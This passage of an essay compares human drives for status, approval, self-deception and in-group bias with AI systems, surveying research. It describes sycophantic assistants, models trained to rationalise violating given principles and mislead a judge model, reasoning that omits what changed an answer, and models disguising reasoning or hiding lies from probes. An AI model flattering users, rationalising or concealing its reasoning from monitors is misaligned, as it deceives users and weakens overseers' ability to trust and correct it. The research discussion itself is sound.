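The wording supports this reading. In a pilot study, Barkett gave the models different credentials, as the human experiments had done, and found a gap of only 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = .23). The large gap appeared after Barkett stated whose judgment took precedence. A model that defers after being told this is following directions, much as it would if told to answer in French. It may have learned from human text what seniors and juniors usually do, but it had no way to show that it wanted to be senior, because neither model could gain or lose rank in the experiment. A test of desire would let a model give up something, such as a correct answer or points in a game, for higher rank, and check whether it still did so when rank brought no further advantage.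 Both models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Dominance hierarchies can emerge among AI agents that were not trained on human text. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum and colleagues (2024) studied groups of agents that learned from reward in repeated contests. Although the researchers did not program a hierarchy or reward rank, the agents developed a hierarchy, enforced it and passed it on to new agents. Its structure resembled the hierarchies of chickens, mice and fish.

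A simple game shows how this can happen. Two agents, A and B, repeatedly compete for a prize worth 1. If one pushes forward and the other yields, the one that pushes gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both yield, they share the prize and get 0.5 each. If both push, both are hurt and get −1 each. Suppose A happens to push early on while B yields. A's estimate of the value of pushing rises towards 1. Because A now pushes, B does better to yield for 0 than to push for −1. B therefore yields, which keeps A's estimate high. An observer would say that A dominates B, although neither agent wants rank. With more agents, each able to recognise the others, the same process can produce a ranking.

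Here the trait comes from the situation. If fighting became harmless, so that two agents that both pushed got 0.4 each, B would do better by pushing than by yielding and getting nothing, and A would lose its dominance. A person with an innate drive for rank, however, would still care about the lost position. Designers who found such a hierarchy among their agents might therefore have more success changing the payoffs than looking for a drive for rank within the agents.

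### Flattery and training on approval

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-documented resemblance between language models and people who want approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. The paper also examined the human judgments that developers use for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a true one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals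 that limited flattery.

Models can also learn to agree with users without approval training. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large models tended to repeat users' political opinions back to them even before any training on human ratings, and that this training did little to increase or reduce the tendency. People online often talk to others who share their opinions, so a model can learn to agree by learning to predict text.

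Approval Reward and approval training both reward an agent for pleasing people, and both can lead it to tell a boss that a bad plan is brilliant. In a person, Approval Reward comes from a brain circuit that reacts to how someone else seems to feel. The reward depends on who that other person is, and the circuit keeps operating for life, including when the person is alone and imagining an audience. In approval training, a language model's reward comes from raters, or from a program trained to predict their choices. This reward usually stops when training ends, so a user's thanks do not reward the finished model. The model still tends to produce the kinds of answers that did well in training.

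A closer human parallel may be the way powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers. Byrnes attributes this partly to the flatterers' wish to impress important people, and partly to powerful people keeping company that pleases them. Approval training resembles the second cause. A ruler who selects courtiers this way could end up with flatterers who only want the salary, and approval training could likewise favour a flattering model even if the model had no concern for anyone's opinion.

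Approval Reward and approval training should produce different behaviour. Approval Reward makes people flatter others, but also makes them proud, eager for credit and sensitive to slights. Approval training should produce these traits only where raters like them, and people who ask an assistant for help seldom enjoy hearing it boast. A model could therefore flatter its users constantly without seeking credit for itself. This is less certain for a model that keeps learning from its users' reactions, or one that has learned during training to pursue approval as a goal, because such a model might come to pursue whatever protects its reputation. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the chance to take credit for another agent's work when nobody would reward it for doing so.

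## Self-deception and motivated reasoning

Someone who hides a mistake from an employer usually knows they made it. After a few weeks of explaining it away, they may sincerely believe that the software was at fault. Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the person wants it to be true. It becomes self-deception when it leads them to a false belief that their own evidence should have ruled out. An AI that deceived itself would be harder to correct than one that only flattered its users, because asking for its honest opinion would produce the same false belief.

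Human minds produce many false beliefs of the same kind, which is odd because false beliefs tend to be harmful. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett distinguish false beliefs that are side effects of an imperfect system from those that natural selection favoured because believing them was useful. Of the two main explanations of self-deception, one treats it as a side effect and the other as something selection favoured, and they lead to different predictions about machines.

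### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Strategic self-deception is the hypothesis that people evolved to hold certain false beliefs because this helps them persuade others. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, and he and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea at length in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). A liar may look nervous or sound strained, and has to keep a true and a false version of events in mind at once. Listeners who notice these signs lose less to liars, so over many generations listeners become more observant and liars need better ways to hide. A liar who believes the lie has nothing to hide, and may also escape the worst of the blame if the truth comes out, because people forgive honest errors more readily than lies.

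The hypothesis depends on there being someone else to persuade. A man may be more likely to get a job if he has convinced himself that he is the best candidate, but convincing himself that he has eaten won't relieve his hunger. The hypothesis therefore explains overconfidence at interviews much better than it explains a private hope that a lump is harmless, which persuades nobody and may delay treatment.

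A mind that deceives itself also needs some way to keep track of the truth. A trader who sincerely believes that a lame horse is sound will sell it for a good price, but might also try to ride it. Lu and Chang (2011), in a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, argue that the mind must keep the truth from itself during the deception and retrieve it afterwards. They also expect people to deceive themselves more when others are more likely to detect the deception. Some psychologists think the mind manages this by dividing the work among its parts. *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy*, an essay on the blog *Living Fossils*, compares the part that explains a person's actions to a press secretary who can deny everything with a clear conscience because they never attend the meetings where the president decides.

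### Thoughts that are rewarding in themselves

Byrnes agrees that motivated reasoning is common, but thinks it would exist even if nobody had ever lied. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), he treats thinking as something people do for reward, like any other action. The piece is part of a series on valence, the brain's ongoing evaluation of its current thought. The brain tends to continue a thought with positive valence, and to drop one with negative valence and try another.

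Wanting something to be true does not directly make people believe it. Someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, however much they hoped for cash, because the brain's model of the world learns from errors in its predictions and not from reward. But reward influences where people look, what they read and whom they talk to, and therefore what the model learns from. Byrnes gives the example of someone who would like to believe that socialists are violent. This person can search for news about violent socialists, read the first fifty stories and avoid thinking about how they chose them. They will then come to believe it through ordinary learning from those stories.

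People find it easier to keep working on a problem in their heads when the idea they have to keep in mind is attractive. To find a way to open a coconut, a person imagines the open coconut and searches for steps that might lead to it. The goal is attractive, so the search is too, and the person keeps going. An inventor looking for flaws in a new gadget has to imagine the gadget failing. That idea is unpleasant, so the inventor is inclined to stop at the first excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why organisations give the job of looking for flaws in a plan to a separate team whose members want to find them.

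In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that if reward could train beliefs completely, people could teach themselves that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would change their minds. Even a small influence from reward could teach them not to check.

Worry seems to contradict this account, since people can spend hours on thoughts they hate. A parent whose child is late home imagines one accident after another. Byrnes replies that some attention is involuntary. An itching arm holds a person's attention whether or not they find it rewarding, and anxiety works similarly, so each time the parent drops one frightening thought, the next is also about the child. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a sceptic could ask how to predict whether an unpleasant thought will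 drive attention away or hold it.

Valence can also distort beliefs by becoming part of a concept, without any decision to ignore evidence. People group things by how they feel about them as well as by shape or colour. Someone who is fond of religion but dislikes Scientology may feel that Scientology isn't really a religion, just as nobody counts a welcome visitor as a pest.

### How wanting could outweigh evidence

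The psychologist Francesco Rigoli has put motivated reasoning into mathematical form. In Rigoli (2026), *Bayes or Pascal?*, belief formation has two unconscious stages. The first combines earlier expectations with new evidence to give each hypothesis H a probability, P(H | O), where O is the new observation. The second treats believing as a choice. For each belief A that a person could adopt, it weighs the value of holding that belief if each hypothesis turns out to be true:

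V(A) = Σ V(A, H) × P(H | O)

The person consciously believes whichever option has the highest total, much as Pascal recommended believing in God for what a believer stood to gain. In Rigoli's hypothetical example, the evidence gives climate change a probability of only 20 per cent, and believing in it is worth 10 to someone if it is real and 2 if it is not. The total is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8, or 3.6. If believing it is a hoax has a total of only 2, this person will believe in climate change despite its low probability. An oil executive with different values would reach the opposite belief from the same evidence.

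The first stage of this model keeps an accurate estimate that the conscious belief doesn't reflect. Rigoli considers the model compatible with strategic self-deception, which requires such an estimate. Byrnes's account doesn't require one. The person who read fifty stories about violent socialists has no better-informed opinion stored elsewhere, because they never collected the evidence for one. In principle, researchers could therefore distinguish the explanations by checking whether a self-deceived mind also holds an accurate estimate. This is very difficult in people, but researchers can at least try it in artificial networks.

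### Checking only the bad news

An agent can deceive itself without misreading the evidence. Suppose a machine tests its own work with a check that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the work is faulty and the machine checks it once, there is a 30 per cent chance that the machine will wrongly believe the work is sound.

Suppose a machine checks its own work. It accepts a pass at once, but after a fail it repeats the check and accepts the second result. Faulty work passes the first check 30 per cent of the time. The machine repeats the check in the other 70 per cent of cases, and the work passes in 30 per cent of those, which adds 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. The machine therefore accepts faulty work as sound 51 per cent of the time, even though the checks themselves are no less reliable.

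A learner could easily pick up this habit. Suppose good news feels like a reward of 1 and bad news like −1, and sound and faulty work are equally common. After a bad result, stopping leaves the machine with −1. A second check has a 42 per cent chance of giving good news, so its expected reward is 0.42 − 0.58, or −0.16, which is much better than −1. After a good result, stopping is worth 1 and checking again is worth only 0.16. A machine that learned from these feelings alone would repeat the check after bad news and stop after good news, even if nobody had given it a drive to think well of its work.

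| Most checks allowed | Believes faulty work is sound | Believes sound work is sound | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 51% | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 66% | 97% | 66% |
| 4 | 76% | 99% | 62% |

Checking bad news a second time doesn't change how often the machine is right, because it removes as many false alarms as it adds missed faults. Feedback that only counted errors would therefore not discourage the habit, at least until the machine began checking three or four times. If a missed fault did much more damage than a false alarm, the machine would do better to double-check good news instead.

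The machine's mistake is to forget a bad result when a good one follows, and to treat the good one as conclusive. The two results cancel out, so they should leave it at 50 per cent. An agent that remembered every check and allowed for its reasons for making them could check any number of times without deceiving itself. The example also assumes that each check is independent, whereas rereading the same faulty gauge would give the same bad result every time.

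### Experiments on people

Zoë Chance and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, gave people a test and printed the answers at the bottom of the page for half of them. Those with the answers scored higher. Everyone then looked over a second test, which had no answers, and predicted how well they would do. The people who had seen the answers to the first test predicted higher scores than the others, as though they had earned their earlier marks, but did no better. They still overestimated their scores when inaccurate predictions cost them money, and a certificate recognising their high score on the first test increased the overestimate.

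Participants had no one to persuade, and their inflated predictions cost them money, so the result fits the by-product account better than strategic self-deception. Part of the effect may not need a motive. Answers often seem obvious once seen, and people may honestly have misjudged how many they would have found alone. The certificate is the best evidence that they also wanted to believe they could have done it alone. In a 2015 follow-up by the same researchers, participants took several more tests without answers. Their overconfidence faded only gradually, and a new chance to cheat quickly revived it.

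Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested Trivers's idea directly in two experiments with 688 people in all. Everyone did a difficult mental task, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done better than other participants. Before these conversations, everyone privately estimated their own performance. Those who expected to persuade someone were more confident. The experimenters also gave people imprecise feedback, which raised some participants' confidence by luck, and the more confident participants were more persuasive.

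This is the strongest evidence that self-deception serves persuasion, and it confirms two steps in Trivers's argument, but it doesn't show that natural selection produced the effect for that purpose. People who expect to argue that they did well will start looking for reasons, and the prospect of payment makes those reasons pleasant to find. On Byrnes's account, this alone would raise their confidence. Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) later studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random, and found that debaters' opinions moved towards the side they had to defend. Everyone at a debate knows that the speakers did not choose their sides, so a speaker has little to gain from being sincere. The change makes more sense as an effect of searching for arguments for one side, although a habit that evolved for real disputes might also operate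 in artificial ones.

A better test would pay everyone the same amount to persuade an audience and vary how easily the audience could spot a lie. Some people would argue face to face and others through short typed messages, which reveal far less about the writer. If Lu and Chang are right, people who expect to argue face to face should deceive themselves more. If self-deception comes only from looking for reasons to believe what one wants to believe, the two groups should differ little.

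The best-known evidence for a general bias towards good news is also the most disputed. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then showed them the average risk for people like them and asked again. About four in five participants changed their estimates more after good news (the average risk was lower than their estimate) than after bad news (it was higher).

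Punit Shah and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that perfectly rational people could produce the same pattern. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of lung cancer is 10 per cent and their own is half that, 5 per cent. They then learn that the average is 7 per cent. The original method counts this as bad news because 7 is more than 5. But the average is lower than the non-smoker thought, so they should reduce their own estimate to 3.5 per cent. The experiment would record them as ignoring bad news when they had responded sensibly to good news. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own, though they admitted that every available method of analysis had important weaknesses.

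Sharot and a colleague replied in 2017 that the bias remained after correcting for these problems. In *Optimism where there is none*, Jason Burton and colleagues (2022) used the same task with neutral events that people had no reason to hope for or fear, and found a similar asymmetry, which wishes can't explain. This is strong evidence against the task as a measure of optimism, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning in general, since the test-takers and debaters did quite different tasks.

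Rigoli finds the overall evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but notes that many researchers remain sceptical. The experiments support a modest version, in which people seek out and remember evidence for what they want to believe. There is much less evidence that people also evolved an ability specifically to hide the truth from themselves.

### Could genes install a false belief?

In a 2026 online exchange, Wei Dai and Byrnes disagreed about whether truth-seeking people are unconsciously pursuing status. Byrnes accepted motivated reasoning but broadly rejected strategic self-deception. He argued that if people don't strategically deceive themselves, it is harder to dismiss those who say they were not trying to impress anyone, although people can misreport their motives in other ways.

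Byrnes illustrates the disagreement with laughter. Simler and Hanson find it suspicious that people don't know what laughter is for, since everyone knows that flinching, which is also involuntary, protects them from a blow. Byrnes doesn't find this suspicious, because people begin life ignorant of everything and the purpose of laughter is harder to discover than that of flinching.

Byrnes also doubts that evolution could have produced such a specific gap in people's knowledge. An image classifier is a program that learns to recognise objects in pictures, starting from random settings. A programmer who can't control which pictures it learns from could not edit its code to make the trained program confused about the tyres of a Toyota Camry and nothing else, because nothing in the code refers to Camry tyres. Some pattern in the trained network will correspond to them, but nobody can predict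 which one. If the human cortex also learns from scratch, it is just as hard for genes to target a belief about laughter or charity.

The analogy is persuasive about specific beliefs, but it allows for broader biases. The programmer could make the classifier learn slowly from dark images, which would make it bad at recognising tyres, black cats and the night sky. Genes have more means of influence than this programmer, because the steering subsystem supplies signals throughout a person's life. They could not make people misunderstand charity in particular, but through Approval Reward they could make it unpleasant to think about anything that might earn disapproval. People would then avoid unflattering explanations of their behaviour in general, including their reasons for giving to charity. If flattering errors also helped them persuade others, natural selection could strengthen the tendency.

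The two sides are closer than they first appear. Von Hippel and Trivers count selective searching and biased interpretation as forms of self-deception, and Byrnes's mechanism produces both. A by-product could also have become stronger because it was useful. But Byrnes's argument rules out separate false beliefs that each have their own genetic instructions, and Simler and Hanson's claim about laughter seems to require something like this.

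Supporters of evolved modules would answer that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, so the comparison with a random network fails. Animals inherit biases about what to learn. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave two groups of rats the same flavoured water, accompanied by flashing lights and clicks. Rats that later became ill avoided the flavour, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the lights and clicks.

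The rats show that genes can shape what an animal comes to believe. But hardwired circuits can recognise taste and nausea, so an inherited link between them doesn't require a learned concept, whereas recognising a thought like "I gave the money to impress my neighbours" does. A press-secretary module would have to identify which of the president's decisions were embarrassing before it could conceal them, which is the problem Byrnes raised. The module could avoid this problem by having little access to any of the decisions and guessing at all of them. But the person would then be ignorant of their noble motives as well as their selfish ones, and something else, such as the wish for approval, would have to make the guesses flattering. Modules could therefore make self-deception easier, but they don't clearly explain how evolution could target a particular belief.

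### Motivated reasoning in language models

Language models can now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for excuses in the text. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately produced motivated reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate benefit or the delayed benefit. They then gave each trained model a list of principles that required the opposite of the behavior they had rewarded, and asked it to apply them one by one.

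Over ten rounds of training, the models in all five settings followed the principles less and less, and their written reasoning increasingly presented the violations as obedience. One model was instructed to favour long-term benefits but recommended an immediate one, writing that the user might not need the larger benefit in a year. Another wrote that writing a racist essay would help society because angry readers would fight racism.

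Howe and Carroll used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's. They then used an untrained copy of Llama to judge whether answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, this copy detected the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. The larger model was misled far less often, missing at most 2 cases in 60.

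The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, on one small model. Their main prompt also asked the model to say which answer it thought correct before it went through the principles, an order that encourages both people and machines to justify a choice they have already made. When the researchers told the model to apply the principles strictly from the start, it followed them more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training progressed.

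Even so, this is good evidence that motivated reasoning can arise without a drive for flattering beliefs. The reward depended on the final answer and on using the right format. The models were not rewarded for making excuses about the principles, which did not appear in training. The excuses probably draw on human writing, which is full of them. The reward made the models prefer certain answers, and their skill at producing plausible text let them justify those answers.

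In the brain, as Byrnes describes it, reward affects beliefs indirectly by guiding attention, while prediction errors train the model of the world. Reinforcement learning on a language model, by contrast, adjusts the same network that holds its knowledge of the world. Reward can therefore reach much more of a language model than the small share of the brain that Alexander imagined it reaching in people. It might distort a language model's conclusions even when the model has all the relevant evidence in front of it, as Howe and Carroll's models did.

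Researchers can also look inside these systems for signs that a conclusion came before the reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint could be an expert's opinion, a tag marking one choice as correct, or an earlier answer that the researchers had written on the model's behalf and asked it to explain. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they classed its reasoning as motivated. They set aside cases in which the model mentioned the hint, and they trained probes, small programs that predict a label from the activity inside a network.

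Before a model wrote anything, the probes could predict whether it would switch, with AUC scores of 65 to 82 per cent. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would score 50. After the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than a separate language model that read all of it. In one test with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted option with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The hint seems to have become important again just before the model answered, although the text never mentioned it.

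"Motivated" means something weaker here than it does for people. The models gained nothing by agreeing with the hint, and changing one's answer when an expert disagrees is often sensible. These cases are troubling because the written reasoning leaves out what changed the answer. The probes also found the hint inside the models, not a concealed belief that the hint was wrong. Strategic self-deception predicts that the truth is still represented internally, so a closer test would look for the model's original answer after it had argued for a different one.

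Some results do not follow the human pattern. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which being honest had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis when correcting the mistake would mean losing a pay rise. Models recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and more often still when they reasoned for longer. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with research in which people became less honest when they had time to think. The research on people is mixed, however. A 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people lied more when acting on intuition if no particular person would be harmed. The models were also advising someone else and would not lose a pay rise themselves. Still, if they had simply absorbed the human habit of rationalizing, more reasoning should have given them more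 opportunity to do it.

Language models do seem to learn motivated reasoning from human text and use it when assigned a role. Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as people with particular political identities. The models were up to 90 per cent more likely to interpret data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the assigned identity. They were imitating partisan reasoning they had already learned, not acting on a new drive, because only their instructions had changed.

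### Does GPT-4o change its mind to match its actions?

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people often relieve it by changing the belief. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view, and their view then shifts towards what they wrote. Under his theory, the shift should be larger if they felt free to refuse, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

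In *Kernels of selfhood*, Steven Lehr and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to evaluate him as a leader. Its evaluations shifted towards the position it had argued. They shifted further when the researchers had told it that it could choose which essay to write, although they had in fact steered it towards one. The researchers suggested that the model had acquired something that works like a human sense of self, but did not claim that it was conscious.

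A simpler explanation for the first result is that the essay was still in the conversation when the model answered the questions, and a page of praise for Putin makes a favourable rating more likely, whoever wrote it. Mirtaheri and Belkin found something similar. Presenting an answer as if the model had given it changed the model's answers more often than an expert's opinion did.

The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, but GPT-4o may fit the textbook prediction better than people do. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards what they had written, but those who felt free to refuse moved no further than the rest. GPT-4o did show the predicted effect of choice. It may have learned how people are supposed to behave in that position from psychology books, or from stories about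 people who stand by their choices. Researchers could test this by showing the model an identical essay and telling it that someone else had freely chosen to write it. If its evaluation of Putin moved just as far, the effect would have little to do with the model having a self.

### Which machines would inherit it?

If self-deception is a by-product of rewarding thoughts, it should appear in any AI that chooses its thoughts by how rewarding they are and seldom finds out that it was wrong. This includes most versions of brain-like AI. Byrnes expects future AI to have motivated reasoning, though he thinks it may not matter very much. Leaving out the social drives would help, because an assistant that cares about admiration has more reasons to avoid the thought that its report is wrong. But it would not fully solve the problem, because any system that wants its plan to work, even a plan to open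 a coconut, will find the thought of failure unrewarding.

A designer who copied only parts of the brain could also make motivated reasoning worse. Anxiety forces people to think about dangers they would rather ignore. The designer might leave it out because it causes misery, and so produce a capable machine that stops looking for faults too soon.

Frequent feedback is a better remedy. Byrnes notes that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because anyone who did would get wet, but a voter can be wrong about politics for decades with almost no personal consequences. In the comments on *Valence & Beliefs*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests training AIs whose only reward, apart from learning to predict data, comes from doing well in forecasting tournaments. Such a system would find accuracy rewarding in itself. The method works best on questions that have clear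 answers within a reasonable time, and the habit might not carry over to questions such as whether the system's own advice did harm.

Fewer designs would inherit strategic self-deception. A whole brain emulation would inherit it along with everything else, and a close copy of the cortex might too, if evolved modules are real. A design that copied only the brain's learning method would not inherit it.

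Self-deception could also arise from the way developers train an AI. In Trivers's account, self-deception evolved because listeners learned to detect lies. Developers would recreate this pressure if they built probes to detect lies in a network's internal activity, then trained the network until the probes stopped responding. This training might make the network honest, but it might also produce a network that hides its lies better or no longer represents its false statements as false. Howe and Carroll cite earlier work in which models learned to disguise their reasoning when training penalised its content. Nobody has shown that such a model would come to believe its own lies, but developers can reduce the risk by using some probes only for monitoring, not for training.

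## In-group bias

In-group bias is the tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. Humans show it with very little prompting. An assistant that judged its own work honestly and didn't care about admiration could still have this bias and treat some people much worse than others. In a machine, it could do more harm than flattery, because the machine might come to see other machines as its group and people as outsiders.

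### The minimal-group experiments

A minimal-group experiment tests whether people favour their own group when the groups are arbitrary and the members know nothing else about each other. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues made the method famous with *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), which describes experiments on schoolboys aged 14 and 15. The boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen in one experiment and chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky in another. The experimenters then privately told each boy his group. As Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*, the groups supposedly reflected the boys' answers but were really random, and no boy knew who else was in his. Each boy then divided money between two others, identified only by a number and a group, and could never give any to himself.

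The boys chose from printed matrices. *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) reproduces a well-known one. The boy picks a column, and the two recipients get the amounts in that column.

| Recipient | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
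| Other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

A boy who wants his group to have as much money as possible should choose the right-hand column, which gives its member 19 and also pays out the most in total. A boy who wants to be fair should choose the middle column. The left-hand column gives his own group's member only 7, but the outsider gets 1, so his side is ahead by 6. Each step to the left takes 1 from his own side and 2 from the other, so moving left makes sense only to someone who cares more about being ahead than about the money. Tajfel and colleagues found that trying to get ahead had the clearest effect on how the boys divided the money.

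To measure this, researchers present the same matrix again with the rows swapped, so that the right-hand column gives a boy's own group both the most money and the biggest lead. Suppose he chooses 10 for his own group and 7 for the other in the version above, nine columns from the right-hand end, but 21 and 17 in the swapped version, two columns from the end. The wish to be ahead has moved his choice by seven columns.

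A modest average bias in these scores can come from a minority who discriminate strongly. When Blank classified 32 participants by their main strategy on this matrix, about half were mostly fair, only seven mainly tried to put their own group ahead, and two favoured the other group. Some of the fair-looking choices may have been random, since random choices also average out near the middle. A whole brain emulation might therefore inherit much of this bias or almost none, depending on whose brain was emulated.

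### Loyalty or expected favours?

Tajfel and John Turner explained the results with social identity theory. People take some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. This would explain why a boy gives up money to put his group ahead. Dunham (2018) similarly argues in *Mere Membership* that many forms of in-group bias follow spontaneously from seeing oneself as a member of a group. These biases appear early in childhood, even in groups that mean nothing.

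The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi explained this favouritism as self-interest. He argued that people expect members of their own group to return favours, though not necessarily to the person who did them, and want to stay in good standing with those who might help them. The boys could not pay themselves, but they knew that other boys were filling in the same booklets and would decide their payments. In 1993 David Karp, Yamagishi and colleagues told some participants that they would get a fixed payment whatever the others decided, and those participants did not favour their own group.

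Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu compared the two theories in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people decided whether to give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision towards an insider would be more generous than one towards an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if group membership made no difference.

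Favouritism averaged 0.42 in games where each person's result depended on what the others did, but only 0.19 in games where one person gave and the other received. It was also stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did. Yamagishi's theory predicts this, since people can't expect loyalty from someone who doesn't know they share a group. Favouritism was stronger, too, when both people acted at once and had to guess what the other would do. The 0.19 in the giving games is harder for the theory to explain. It could come from social identity, or from a habit that people bring into the laboratory from ordinary life, where being kind to their own group usually benefits them.

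Balliet and colleagues also concluded that the bias came from helping insiders more, not from wanting to harm outsiders. This is mildly reassuring about people, but a machine with the same bias could still seriously harm outsiders if it controlled something they needed.

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes two explanations for the bias. People may care more about the welfare of insiders, or they may believe that insiders will behave better. If the bias is a preference supplied by an innate drive, a machine should get it only if someone copies the drive. If it comes from beliefs, any learner that keeps track of who returns favours could develop it, and could lose it when the facts changed. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) notes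 that recent research doubts whether preferences and beliefs can be completely separated in people, and instead studies how favouritism develops over repeated exchanges.

Evidence from many countries doesn't settle whether in-group bias is innate or learned either. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, studied 1,850 people and found more discrimination where society was more uncertain. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, that study found favouritism in every country but in very different amounts. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, found that people generally cooperate more with their compatriots. An innate drive could produce this pattern, but so could learning, because people everywhere grow up in families and communities whose members help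 each other.

### Pleasure at a rival's misfortune

Strong rivalry can change what people feel when they see someone suffer. Mina Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske (2011) scanned 18 devoted fans of either the Boston Red Sox or the New York Yankees, rival baseball teams, while they watched simulated plays. When the rival team failed, even against a third team, the fans reported pleasure, and activity rose in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system. The fans whose ventral striatum responded most to the rival's failures also said they would be more likely to harm a rival fan.

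Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern with physical pain. Football fans watched supporters of their own team and of a rival team receive painful electric shocks, and could offer to take some of the pain themselves. Fans were more likely to help a fellow supporter if their own anterior insula responded strongly to that person's pain. This region is involved both in feeling pain and in seeing others feel it. Fans were less likely to help a rival if their nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded strongly to the rival's pain.

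These studies were small and their participants were passionate fans, so most people may react quite differently to most strangers. As with the scans of social status, a response in the striatum doesn't show that the pleasure is innate, and fans learn which teams to hate. The fans' reports of what they might do to a rival are also weak evidence of what they would do.

Cikara, Emile Bruneau and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem of old hatreds by putting people into new teams that competed directly. Participants then read about good and bad things, unrelated to the contest, that had happened to various people. They felt less sympathy for members of the other team and more pleasure at their misfortunes. When the researchers added people who belonged to neither team, the difference seemed to come more from hostility to rivals than from unusual warmth towards teammates. This is the opposite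 of what Balliet and colleagues found for cooperation, probably because these teams were competing directly. The bias persisted after the other team had fallen behind and was no longer a threat, but it shrank when the researchers made the teams seem less like unified groups.

### Sympathy Reward and its reversal

Byrnes's proposed social circuit could produce both weaker sympathy and pleasure at others' suffering. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether one's brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself.

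| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward changes sign when the other person is an enemy, so the enemy's suffering becomes pleasant. Byrnes calls this Schadenfreude Reward. People also find it rewarding when an enemy is annoyed with them in particular. Byrnes calls this Provocation Reward and thinks it makes people want to pick fights.

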